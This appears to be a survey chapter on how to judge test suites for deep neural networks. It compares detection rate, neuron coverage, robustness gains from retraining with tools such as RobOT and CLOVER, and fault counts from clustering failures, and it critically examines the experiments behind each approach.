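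They call the spread of answers output impartiality, and measure it with a formula that ecologists use to describe how evenly animals are divided among species:

output impartiality = −Σ p_k · log(p_k) ÷ log(number of classes)

Here p_k is the share of test cases that the network assigns to class k. The score is 1 if the network spreads 100 images evenly over ten classes, and 0 if it labels all of them 8. Of 64 correlations between coverage and impartiality, 21 were negative. More than half were positive, but most of these were weak and only 3 were strong, so these figures alone hardly show that coverage skews the network's predictions.

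A separate experiment gives stronger evidence for that argument. The researchers took 30 images of each digit that one of their networks classified correctly and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network now classified 45% of the altered images as 8s, and impartiality fell from 1 to 0.26. Because 8s activate more neurons than most other digits, the search could raise coverage by making other digits look more like 8s to the network.

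This suite has a respectable detection rate. The network answered 8 for about 135 of the 300 images, and at most 30 of those answers can have been right, so it failed on at least 105 images, or 35%. But in all 105 of those failures, it made the same mistake of wrongly answering 8. The two strong correlations between coverage and detection rate may reflect something similar. In exactly those two cases, the correlations between coverage and impartiality were −0.70 and −0.76, so suites with more coverage tended to find more failures but also produced more lopsided answers.

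The researchers want testers to pursue all three properties together because an attack can reach a high detection rate by ruining the images, or high coverage by pushing predictions towards one class. They found that DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, had turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer. Counting a wrong angle on a white image as a failure raises the detection rate without showing anything about the model's driving. Whether such inputs should count at all is a separate dispute.

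### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with estimates of the model's robustness rather than with the detection rate. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR10 and attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and CW. They then retrained each network three times, each time adding the successful images from one attack to the original training data, which gave them 100 models in total. The whole study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

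The researchers estimated robustness using the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must move before the network's answer could change. Neither measure depends on the success of a particular attack.

The first comparison used the same ordinary test images for every model. Models on which those images activated more neurons tended to have slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The paper treats these results as evidence against coverage, but because every model was tested on the same images, they don't show whether coverage helps a tester choose between suites for one model. The correlation with CLEVER scores might arise because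 robust networks have fewer active neurons on any input.

In the second comparison, which is closer to what a tester needs, Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial images raised the test set's coverage with how much robustness changed after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion. The only significant correlation was negative, between a criterion based on the most active neurons and the CLEVER scores of the CIFAR10 models. Later studies by Yan and colleagues (2020) and Yang and colleagues (2022) also question whether higher coverage is associated with better models.

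The detection rate wouldn't have predicted the change in robustness any better than neuron coverage here. Dong and colleagues kept only the images on which an attack had succeeded, so every added set had a detection rate of 100% against its original network. Robustness still changed by different amounts, and neither measure could have predicted which network would gain most. The researchers suggest that retraining can produce a rather different network. They also concede that measuring robustness is an open problem, so some of the missing correlation may be due to poor estimates.

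### Whether the attack did the work

Zenan Li, Xiaoxing Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the failures credited to high coverage in the early studies came from the adversarial search that generated the inputs. Dong and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. If so, a search designed to cause errors can succeed in almost any region, and visiting more regions gives it no particular advantage.

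The table of attack success fits this explanation well. Attacks succeeded most often when Harel-Canada and colleagues gave coverage no weight but kept the search for errors. DeepGauge's images also came from attacks, so its experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from that of the search. A fairer test would use inputs not designed to cause errors, form suites of equal size with high and low coverage, and compare their detection rates. DeepGini's experiments came close to this by ranking ordinary test images, and several coverage-based rankings did worse than a random order.

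### A newer criterion and the same yardstick

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed another coverage criterion, neural coverage (NLC), after listing eight requirements that a criterion should meet. NLC measures how much the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary, individually and together, and adds up the results. It uses no threshold. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines both the criterion and how its designers tested it.

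Kim and colleagues first object that NLC can fall when a suite grows. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains both original tests. Yuan and colleagues had ignored inputs that don't raise the score to avoid this, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. The network's final layer also contributed more than 89% of the total in every case they examined, although the score is meant to describe all the layers.

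Their criticism of the evaluation bears more directly on the detection rate. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a suite of successful adversarial examples must have higher coverage than the ordinary test set under any sound criterion. They also built a suite of adversarially altered images that didn't change the network's answers, and assumed it should have lower coverage than the ordinary images. NLC was the only criterion that produced this order. But the order depends on the assumption that a suite with more failures is better, so matching it can't show that coverage measures anything beyond failures.

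Kim and colleagues tested the second assumption with mutants, which are networks with deliberate faults that imitate developers' mistakes. A suite kills a mutant if it exposes the fault. Of 101 CIFAR-10 mutants, the ordinary test images killed 44 and the altered images killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but they clearly weren't the weak suite that the assumption required. The alterations caused no new failures on the original network, so they couldn't have raised its detection rate. The researchers suggest that such images are useful because they lie closer to the boundary between classes, where a changed network is more likely to give a different answer.

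### Coverage as a measure of thoroughness

Defenders of coverage can reply that all these studies judged it by the wrong standard. Although they criticize NLC, Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a broad suite that triggers none. Likewise, a suite of 100 adversarial images of the digit seven could have a detection rate of 100% while leaving the other nine digits untested. Adding passing tests for those digits would make the suite more thorough but lower its detection rate.

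The reply is logically sound. Engineers still use code coverage to find untested code, even though Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that it was not strongly correlated with the effectiveness of test suites for ordinary programs. But accepting the reply means giving up the claim that first made neuron coverage attractive. Ma and colleagues had proposed their criteria as indicators of a suite's ability to detect defects.

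Defenders also still need to show that neuron coverage measures thoroughness. The experiment with the eights makes that harder, because coverage rose while the network's answers became less varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues add that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so activating one doesn't show that a suite has tested a particular feature. A defender could answer that any measure becomes unreliable when a search is designed to maximise it, and that coverage may still be informative about images that people collected in the ordinary way. That is plausible, but the attack-based experiments can't show whether it is true.

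Kim and colleagues propose a fairer test of coverage. A researcher would build a sequence of suites, each containing all of the previous one, and check how coverage changes as the suites can expose more real or deliberately introduced faults. The detection rate would be a poor measure for this test because it can fall from one suite to the next even as the number of faults exposed rises.

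## The case for judging a suite by the model it produces

Wang and colleagues built RobOT, a framework that combines testing with retraining, after several studies had found that raising neuron coverage did little to make networks more robust. Their argument also counts against the detection rate. Patching a program usually removes the bug without breaking anything else, so the test that revealed the bug is useful. Retraining a network on a failing test may correct its output on many similar inputs or only on that one, and it may make the network worse elsewhere, so the failure alone doesn't show that the test is useful. If the purpose of testing is to improve the system, judging a test requires considering how retraining on it changes the network.

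On this view, the value of a suite T is the improvement that it brings about:

gain(T) = accuracy of R(f, T) on H − accuracy of f on H

Here f is the original network, R is the retraining procedure, R(f, T) is the retrained network, and H is a set of altered inputs not used in retraining. If the network classifies 20% of H correctly before retraining and 65% afterwards, the gain is 45 percentage points. The detection rate isn't in the formula, so two suites with detection rates of 100% can have very different gains.

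### The loop of testing and retraining

RobOT starts with a trained network, its training data and a required level of empirical robustness, say 80%. It then repeats four steps:

1. Attack the validation images and measure the network's accuracy on the results. Stop if the accuracy meets the requirement.
2. Generate new tests against the current network.
3. Add those tests, with their correct labels, to the training data.
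4. Retrain the network on the enlarged data and return to step 1.

The developer can also stop when the testing budget runs out. The developer also has to check that accuracy on ordinary images hasn't fallen too far. Step 2 needs new tests each time because the retrained network has different weaknesses from the old one.

### Why two failures can differ in training value

Suppose two altered images of a 7 both make a digit classifier answer 2:

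| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 1 | Loss | DeepGini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Image B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.04 |

Images A and B each add one failure to the count. A slight change to the weights would correct the answer for A but might help with little else. Correcting B takes a larger change, which is more likely to correct other altered sevens too, yet DeepGini would rank A first.

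Wang and colleagues take this idea from adversarial training, which looks for the altered version of each image with the highest loss and trains the network on it. Their simplest measure, zero-order loss, is the network's loss on the test case, which is 0.80 for A and 4.61 for B. It works for comparing tests made from the same original image, or seed. Comparisons between seeds are less reliable because some seeds produce high losses easily, and what the network learns from those tests may not carry over to other images.

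The second measure, first-order loss (FOL), estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack continued. Let x₀ be the seed, x′ the test and g the gradient of the loss at x′. Then

FOL(x′) = the largest value of (x − x′) · g for any x within distance ε of x₀

The product (x − x′) · g estimates how much the loss changes when x′ moves to x. A value near zero means the attack has almost reached the highest loss available near that seed, so a low FOL indicates a strong test. FOL makes tests from different seeds easier to compare, and calculating it takes only one gradient.

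If ε limits the change to each pixel, the formula becomes

FOL(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x₀) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. Many testing tools instead limit the straight-line (L2) distance between the two images. For these, the paper gives

FOL(x′) = ε‖g‖₂

where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient. This version seems to contain a slip. The derivation treats the permitted region as if its centre were the test x′, although the centre is the seed x₀. The second term should therefore remain, as it does in the per-pixel version. Suppose ε is 0.5, the gradient has length 2, and the test has already moved the full distance in the direction of the gradient. The paper's formula gives 1, while the full one gives 1 − 1 = 0, correctly indicating that the attack has nowhere higher to go. The shorter formula measures how steep the loss is at the test, which is related to the remaining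 room for increase but can rank tests differently.

RobOT can use FOL to choose tests in two ways. The bi-end strategy (BE-ST) takes half the suite from the tests with the lowest FOL values and half from those with the highest, so it mixes strong tests with weak ones. The idea of mixing them comes from work on improving adversarial training. The k-multisection strategy (KM-ST) divides the range of FOL values into equal sections and picks the same number of tests at random from each.

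RobOT can also generate tests by altering a seed in small steps that make the network's current answer less likely and increase FOL. It keeps an altered image for further steps if FOL reaches a new high or falls almost to zero, and adds the image to the suite only if the answer has changed.

### What RobOT's experiments found

The researchers trained LeNet-5 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR10. They produced four pools of tests, one with the FGSM and PGD attacks and one each with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT, tools that search for inputs that raise neuron coverage. They selected between 1% and 10% of the tests from each pool with BE-ST, KM-ST or DeepGini. They then retrained the network and measured its accuracy on 20,000 adversarial images, half from each attack.

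RobOT's selections produced more robust networks than DeepGini's in all but one case. The paper reports average advantages of 30.48%, 84.62%, 54.91% and 35.92% for the four pools. Its abstract reports a 67.02% increase in robustness, "50.65% higher" than DeepGini, but neither figure appears in the tables or follows from them. The four advantages average 51.5%, so the 50.65% probably summarises the same comparison. These percentages must be relative to DeepGini's gain, because networks retrained on tests from the three coverage tools gained between 31% and 53% on average, which rules out a lead of 84.62 percentage points. If DeepGini's selection raised accuracy by 40 points, an advantage of 50.65% would mean RobOT's raised it by about 60.

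The 67.02% is more likely a gain in percentage points. The tables imply that the retrained networks averaged about 64% accuracy on the adversarial images, including DeepGini's weaker results. RobOT's own selections could therefore have produced a gain of 67 points if the networks started close to zero.

The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers seem to have used one set of adversarial images per dataset instead of generating new attacks against each retrained network, as their definition of empirical robustness requires.

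Retraining with 10% of the attack images included did little harm to accuracy on ordinary test images, which fell by 0.07 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.26 on CIFAR10 and 1.71 on SVHN.

The comparison with ADAPT is the most relevant to the detection rate. Both tools ran for the same time on each network, and the researchers retrained the network on whatever failures each tool had found. The averages over the four datasets were:

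| Running time | Failures found by RobOT | Failures found by ADAPT | Gain with RobOT (points) | Gain with ADAPT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 | 4,480 | 29.3 | 16.0 |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 | 9,026 | 38.6 | 24.3 |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.1 | 34.2 |

A tester who counted failures would choose ADAPT every time. The detection rate couldn't distinguish the suites, because every test in them is a failure. Wang and colleagues observe that ADAPT tends to produce many tests around a single seed, not all of which help with robustness. Much of RobOT's lead comes from Fashion-MNIST, though, where it was 42 points after 20 minutes, compared with an average of about 9 on the other three datasets.

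The paper also calls FOL strongly correlated with robustness. Its evidence comes from comparing three versions of each network, retrained with none, 5% or 10% of the generated tests. Adversarial images had lower FOL values on the more robust versions. FOL may therefore help a developer judge whether a network has improved, but the comparison doesn't show that a test's FOL predicts how much the network will learn from that test.

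### Retesting on failures kept out of training

Rerunning the test that exposed a bug is a sensible check on a programmer's fix, but the same check can mislead for a retrained network. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* that the network can memorise the old tests and their labels during retraining, so it may pass them all and still fail on a slightly different image. They therefore measure improvement only on failures kept out of retraining.

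The researchers retrained each network on tests made by altering training images, then measured its improvement on a separate set of 20,000 test images altered with FGSM and PGD. They also tested networks that had already undergone adversarial training, but chose not to retrain them. The search for failures in those networks had started from test images, so retraining on the results would have exposed them to the test set.

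Even with the images separated, a suite's measured value depends partly on which failures the tester holds out. The 20,000 held-out images came from only two kinds of attack, FGSM and PGD, both run against the original network instead of the retrained one. When Jingyi Wang and colleagues, the RobOT group, tried their retrained networks on tests from the three coverage tools, accuracy was 19 to 26 points lower than on FGSM and PGD images. On CIFAR10, networks retrained with BE-ST selections still failed on about three quarters of DeepXplore's tests.

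### Contextual confidence

Haipeng Wang and colleagues, the group behind the 2024 paper, use held-out retesting to evaluate a tool called CLOVER. It chooses tests by contextual confidence (CC), which measures how firmly the network makes the same mistake on nearby images. CLOVER adds small random changes to a failing test, 20 times in the main experiments, and averages the probability that the network gives to the same wrong answer:

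CC(t) = [ p_v(t + d₁) + … + p_v(t + d_k) ] ÷ k

Here v is the network's wrong answer to t, d₁ to d_k are the random changes, and p_v is the probability of v. In the paper's example, the wrong answer has probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70 for three neighbours of one test, so that test's CC is 0.57. Another test has a CC of 0.82, although the network gives both tests the same output. The researchers expect the second test to be a better training example, because correcting it should also correct more of its neighbours. Unlike FOL, CC requires only the network's outputs.

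To generate tests, CLOVER records the alteration that has produced the highest CC so far for each seed. For a 7 that the network misreads as a 2, for example, it reuses successful alterations from other 7s misread as 2s, combines them with the current alteration, and then takes a few steps that raise the loss. When it assembles the suite, it takes the best test from every seed before taking a second from any.

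The experiments used VGG16 on Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 on SVHN, ResNet20 on CIFAR10 and ResNet56 on CIFAR100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The researchers varied the running time from 30 minutes to five hours and the suite size from 1,000 to 6,000 tests. CLOVER had the largest gain in all 64 combinations, with an average of 55.0 points, compared with 32.2 for RobOT and 28.3 for ADAPT. With five hours and 6,000 tests, the gains in percentage points were:

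| Dataset | ADAPT | RobOT | CLOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60.6 | 71.7 | 83.8 |
| SVHN | 31.3 | 36.1 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR10 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR100 | 24.4 | 31.6 | 63.0 |

Average ordinary accuracy stayed within one point of where it had started on every network.

In a second experiment, each method selected from the same pools of adversarial images and was compared with random selection, which the RobOT experiments had not included. CLOVER's method beat random selection in all 84 comparisons, by 3 to 7 points on average depending on the network. KM-ST beat random selection in 39 comparisons, about half, and BE-ST did so in 12. DeepGini always did worse than random selection, so it was a weak baseline for RobOT to beat, at least for choosing among tests that already fail. These results come from a rival group, but Chen and colleagues, who extended RobOT into a framework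 called QuoTE, had also found random selection surprisingly close to KM-ST in some cases.

The best evidence that failures differ in training value is a simpler comparison by Haipeng Wang and colleagues, who sorted one pool of adversarial images into five bands by CC and retrained networks on equal-sized suites from each band. With 6,000 tests, the gain from the highest band exceeded the gain from the lowest by 8 points on Fashion-MNIST, 21 on SVHN, 31 on CIFAR10 and 13 on CIFAR100. Suites from the highest band also beat suites up to twice their size from the lowest. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the detection rate, because every image in the pool was a failure.

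The researchers also replaced CC with the DeepGini score throughout CLOVER. In five hours this version found more failures than the original on all four networks, for example 214,958 against 144,247 on CIFAR10. Yet its average gain was 32.1 points, compared with 55.9 for the original. With FOL in place of CC the average was 45.8, and with a preference for low CC it was 34.7. Removing the borrowed alterations lowered the gain by only about 4.5 points, so most of CLOVER's advantage seems to come from how it scores tests.

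The paper doesn't compare CLOVER's retrained networks with networks that were adversarially trained from the start, with new attacks at every training step. A developer could use that method and skip the separate testing stage, so the gains don't show that a carefully chosen suite is the best way to get a robust network.

### Repairing part of a network

Patching and retraining differ less sharply than the RobOT argument implies, because developers can also repair part of a network. Some methods, such as Arachne, adjust selected weights directly. Others add new parts, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) do for image classifiers in *DeepPatch*.

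Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that retraining can cause. They cite earlier studies in which raising a CIFAR10 network's robustness to 45% reduced its ordinary accuracy by as much as 15%. RobOT and CLOVER avoided losses on this scale, but they used small alterations and limited numbers of tests. Wei and colleagues wanted to train on many images with both small and large alterations, including heavy blur and shifts in position.

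DeepPatch works on filters, the groups of weights that scan an image for patterns such as edges. It switches off each filter in turn and measures the network's accuracy on altered validation images. The filters whose removal helps most, or does the least harm, become candidates for replacement. DeepPatch adds a new filter with random weights for each candidate, then trains only the new filters on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, leaving the original weights unchanged.

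The patched network also has to switch between the original and replacement filters. At the first patched layer, DeepPatch compares the outputs of the two sets and calculates the share of positions at which exactly one is active. If the original filters produce the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and the replacements produce 1, 1, 1, 1, they disagree at three of four positions, or 75%. Altered images tend to cause more disagreement, so DeepPatch sets a threshold halfway between the average disagreement for ordinary validation images and the average for the augmented validation set. It uses the replacement filters throughout the network when an image's disagreement exceeds that threshold.

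An ordinary image below the boundary gets the same answer the original network would have given. Accuracy can still drop when an ordinary image falls above it, so preserving accuracy depends on how well the boundary separates ordinary images from the others. Across six networks and four datasets, Wei and colleagues report that DeepPatch retained accuracy on ordinary images and substantially improved robustness. The methods they compared it with either lost much more accuracy on ordinary images or gained little robustness.

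DeepPatch makes repairing a network more like patching ordinary software, since the developer can limit what changes. But the developer still can't assume that every failing test is useful. The replacement filters learn from examples and can memorise them, so the developer has to check the repaired network on failures it hasn't seen. The same suite might also be worth more with DeepPatch than with retraining, if strong alterations would otherwise ruin accuracy on ordinary inputs.

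### Cost, delay and the training recipe

Judging suites by their gain takes a lot of computation. The comparison of selection methods in the CLOVER paper required 420 retrained networks, while a detection rate requires only predictions and labels. Supporters can reply that testers don't need to retrain a network for every candidate suite if a quicker measure predicts the gain. CC needs only a few extra predictions per test, and CLOVER took less than ten seconds to choose 6,000 tests from a pool of about 470,000. But somebody still has to run the retraining experiments to find out whether the quicker measure works. FOL had a plausible theory behind it and beat DeepGini, but turned out to be little better than random selection.

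The gain from retraining is also known too late for some decisions, such as which images to label this week. Repeating the loop of labeling and retraining helps a little, because the results of one round can guide the next. An outside tester who can't retrain the network, or a team deciding whether to release it as it stands, needs to know about the current network rather than how much retraining would improve it.

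The training recipe is a harder problem because more computing time doesn't remove it. The gain can change with the learning rate, the length of retraining or the share of original data. Haipeng Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one typical retraining procedure. Rankings have changed between studies. BE-ST did better than KM-ST in some of the original RobOT results, so Wei and colleagues chose it to represent RobOT, but KM-ST did slightly better in 72 of the 84 comparisons in the CLOVER paper. The studies also used different networks and pools of tests, so the recipe may not be the only reason.

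Supporters can fairly answer that a suite's detection rate also depends on the model. Researchers can also compare suites under the same recipe, as the RobOT and CLOVER experiments did. This comparison is enough for a developer who already has a recipe and wants to know which tests to use with it. A developer with a different recipe has less reason to trust the published ranking unless it has held up under several other recipes.

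## The case for counting distinct faults

A tester who can't retrain a network can still ask how many different problems a suite has exposed. In ordinary software, a hundred crashes from one faulty line are worth little more than the first, because fixing the line stops them all. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) argues that the same principle should apply to networks. Many of a network's failures seem to share a cause, and each repeat adds to the detection rate, so a tester who maximises the rate can use up a whole labelling budget on one problem.

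The simplest way to measure variety is to count types of error, as Huang and colleagues did for their selection method, DeepFeature. If each pair of true class and wrong answer is one type, a digit classifier can make at most 90 types of error, and a suite of sevens misread as twos exposes only one of them. This count needs only labels and predictions, but it is crude because it groups together errors with different causes, such as a barred seven and a blurred seven that are both misread as 2. On a task with two classes, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the count cannot exceed 2.

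### From failures to faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate faults by grouping failures that resemble each other. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the training and test images and collect every image that it misclassifies.
2. Use VGG-16, here a separate network that has already learned from ImageNet, to describe each image with 512 numbers, called features. Add the true class and the wrong answer as two more features.
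3. Compress the features into fewer numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters separated by sparse regions and leaves isolated images out.

Each cluster counts as one fault. A suite reveals that fault if at least one of its failures belongs to the cluster.

The researchers tried several settings and kept those that scored best on two measures of cluster quality, the Silhouette score and DBCV. Both run from −1 to 1 and are higher when clusters are compact and well separated. The six combinations of network and dataset produced between 85 and 187 clusters. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, 1,215 test failures and 8,055 training failures formed 85 clusters. HDBSCAN left 3% to 9% of the test failures unclustered, and the researchers dropped these from their experiments.

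### Whether a cluster is a fault

Failures that look alike don't necessarily have the same cause. To check whether the failures in a cluster did, the researchers retrained a network on the original training data plus 85% of the images in that cluster. They then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. The original network had failed on every one of these test images, so its accuracy on them was 0%. If a cluster represents one fault, the retrained network should correctly classify most of the images held back from that cluster and few of the images in other clusters.

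They did this for the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on three random clusters for each of four datasets: MNIST, Udacity (road photographs with steering angles), AndroZoo (harmless and malicious Android apps) and IMDb (film reviews). The average accuracies after retraining were:

| Study | Data | Rest of the same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
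| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 65% | 28% |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST | 67% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Udacity | 87% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AndroZoo | 81% | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | IMDb | 79% | 16% |

(The paper gives 66.64% for the 12-layer network, but its ten listed values average 64.64%.)

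After retraining on one of the AndroZoo clusters, the network correctly classified 42% of the failures in the other clusters (last column). This is a reason to doubt that the clusters' faults are unrelated, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that each cluster represents a unique fault and that retraining on one cluster doesn't fix the faults behind the others.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault can partly fix related ones. But the gains on other clusters barely depended on which cluster they used for retraining, ranging from 27% to 29% for the 12-layer network and from 28% to 31% for ResNet20. A simpler explanation is that almost any retraining would have corrected some of these images. The original network had failed on all of them, so changing its weights could not lower its accuracy on them.

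Neither study reports the control that would settle this, which is retraining on the original data alone or with randomly chosen failures added. If that also corrected about 28% of the CIFAR-10 failures, the gains on other clusters would not be evidence of shared faults, and the clusters could be as separate as the researchers believe. If it corrected far fewer, the clusters would overlap considerably. The gap between the two columns, 37 to 68 points, does show that the clusters help predict which failures retraining will correct together.

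This evidence still doesn't show that the failures in a cluster share a cause. The clusters in the first study depend partly on the true class and the wrong answer, so most images in a cluster probably share a label. Training on many sevens labelled "7" should make a network more likely to answer 7 for similar images, whatever caused the original errors. Comparing the clusters with random groups of sevens misread as twos would show how much clustering adds to a plain count of error types.

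### Diversity, coverage and the fault count

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted a measure that could predict how many faults a suite would reveal without running the network or buying labels. Their best candidate was geometric diversity. For a suite S, let V be a table with one row of VGG-16 features for each image. Then

GD(S) = det( V · Vᵀ )

The determinant, det, gives the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, the two rows point in more similar directions and the determinant falls to 0.36. Two identical images give 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The determinant is also always 0 if the suite contains more images than features.

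The researchers first tested whether geometric diversity responds to variety. They took 20 sets of 100 images from a single class and gradually replaced images until each set covered all the classes. Geometric diversity rose at every step. Another measure, based on file compression, hardly changed and took about an hour per set, so they abandoned it.

They then drew 60 random suites of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated the Spearman correlation between diversity and the number of faults. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the suites identically. For LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on MNIST, LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST and the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39. Most were statistically significant, but even the highest accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the suites' ranks.

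Coverage did worse, as most of its correlations with faults were not significant and some changed sign with the size of the suite. For neuron boundary coverage on LeNet-1, the correlation was −0.30 with 100 images and 0.32 with 200. Most studies that proposed coverage criteria had validated them on adversarial images, but the suites here contained only ordinary images. Earlier studies that used ordinary images had also found no significant correlation between coverage and failures.

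The evidence for diversity may be circular, because a suite that is spread out in VGG-16's features may reach more clusters of any kind. To check, the researchers clustered the entire test set, including correctly classified images, for two of the networks. The number of these clusters a suite covered had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults it found. This makes the simplest form of circularity less likely, but the diversity score and the fault count still depend on the same features.

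It's also unclear how much the fault count differed from a failure count in the smaller suites. This LeNet-5 was 87.85% accurate, so it would fail on about 12 digits in a random suite of 100. If the 85 clusters were equal in size, those 12 failures would come from about 11 of them. Yet the researchers found no significant correlation between diversity and the misprediction rate in unpublished preliminary experiments. Very unequal cluster sizes might explain this discrepancy.

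Choosing tests for diversity alone doesn't seem to work well. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, tests selected for geometric diversity found 3.95 clusters on average, compared with 4.01 for randomly selected tests. The diverse suites contained about as many failures as the random ones, and tests that the model passes reveal no faults, however varied they are.

### DeepGD

The same group built DeepGD to select inputs for both uncertainty and diversity. It searches over whole suites instead of ranking inputs one by one, because an input's contribution to diversity depends on the other inputs in the suite. It scores each suite on the average DeepGini score of its inputs and on its geometric diversity.

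DeepGD searches with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one goal. It starts with 700 random suites and runs for 300 generations. To combine two suites, it sorts each by DeepGini score, cuts both at the same random point and joins the more uncertain parts. To alter a suite, it takes the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini scores, finds the half of them that adds least to diversity, and replaces that half with random inputs.

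The algorithm usually returns several suites, none of which beats another on both uncertainty and diversity. DeepGD picks the suite closest to an ideal that combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found among them. The paper's distance formula doesn't put the two scores on a common scale. Average uncertainty can't exceed 1, while two sample suites of four digits have diversity scores of 13.20 and 18.28. Unless the software rescales the scores, diversity will dominate the final choice.

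Aghababaeyan and colleagues judge the result by their version of the fault detection rate, which is the number of distinct faults a suite reveals divided by the most it could have revealed. When the suite is no larger than the number of faults in the dataset, this rate can't exceed the defect detection rate, because revealing a fault takes at least one failure. If 100 inputs produce 60 failures from 45 clusters, 15 of the failures are repeats, so the defect detection rate is 60% and the fault detection rate is 45%.

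The DeepGD paper compares its method with nine others on five network designs and four image datasets. DeepGD had the highest fault detection rate throughout. It was up to 4 percentage points ahead of the second-best method and up to 14 ahead of the worst method that also needs no access to the network's internals, excluding random selection, which did far worse. The researchers recommend DeepGD mainly because its lead was consistent, while the ranking of the other methods changed with the dataset, network and suite size.

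DeepGD's lead of at most 4 points is modest, and the comparison favored it. DeepGD uses VGG-16 features to choose diverse images, and the researchers used VGG-16 features to define the faults. DeepGini ranks inputs by the network's probabilities alone, so it doesn't benefit from this overlap. Repeating the comparison with clusters from another feature extractor would show how much of the lead remains.

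### Many failures in few clusters

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes cases in which the detection rate and the fault count disagree sharply. One of their 15 methods, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), prefers inputs whose activity inside the network lies close to training examples of another class. Another, distribution-aware test selection (DAT), takes uncertain inputs from those that resemble the training data and chooses at random from the rest. Each selected 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, or 125 on average. For one network on film reviews, the averages were:

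| Reviews | DSA failures | DSA clusters | DAT failures | DAT clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half corrupted | 120.75 | 2 | 47.75 | 10 |
| Original | 118.75 | 2.5 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Half adversarial | 120.5 | 3.25 | 46.5 | 7.25 |
| Mostly positive | 119 | 2 | 45.75 | 2 |

On the half-corrupted reviews, DSA's detection rate was about 97% and DAT's was 38%, yet DAT's failures formed five times as many clusters as DSA's. A tester who wanted to know how many kinds of review the network gets wrong would have good reason to choose DAT, even though its detection rate is lower.

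The first row needs caution because the paper prints exactly the same cluster counts for all 15 methods on a set of customer reviews, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. But the same pattern appears in the original and adversarial reviews, and in images. On a half-adversarial set of MNIST digits, every input that DSA selected was a failure, but those failures formed only 6.75 clusters on average. Random selection found half as many failures, in 11.25 clusters.

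Across all the classification settings, DSA found the most failures and the most clusters, averaging 10.16 clusters compared with 7.06 for entropy, the runner-up. A tester who chose a method by its detection rate would therefore usually get a good fault count too. But DSA's selections were the worst for retraining on average, so neither a high detection rate nor a high cluster count guarantees useful training data.

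### Objections to counting clusters

Changing the tools can change which faults are identified. When Zhang and colleagues grouped film reviews using features from the language model RoBERTa, the two quality scores averaged 0.92, compared with 0.11 for BERT, a similar model. For Android apps, replacing UMAP with an older compression technique, principal component analysis, lowered the average from 0.87 to −0.21. Choosing the highest-scoring tools is sensible, but a high score only shows that the clusters are compact.

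The cluster counts can also differ for the same tests. DeepGini and entropy must rank film reviews in the same order because there are only two classes, and in these experiments they found identical numbers of failures. For one network, however, the DeepGini suites averaged 2.75 clusters and the entropy suites 4, possibly because UMAP involves some randomness. A difference of one cluster between two methods therefore means little, although the gap between 2.5 and 7.5 is harder to dismiss.

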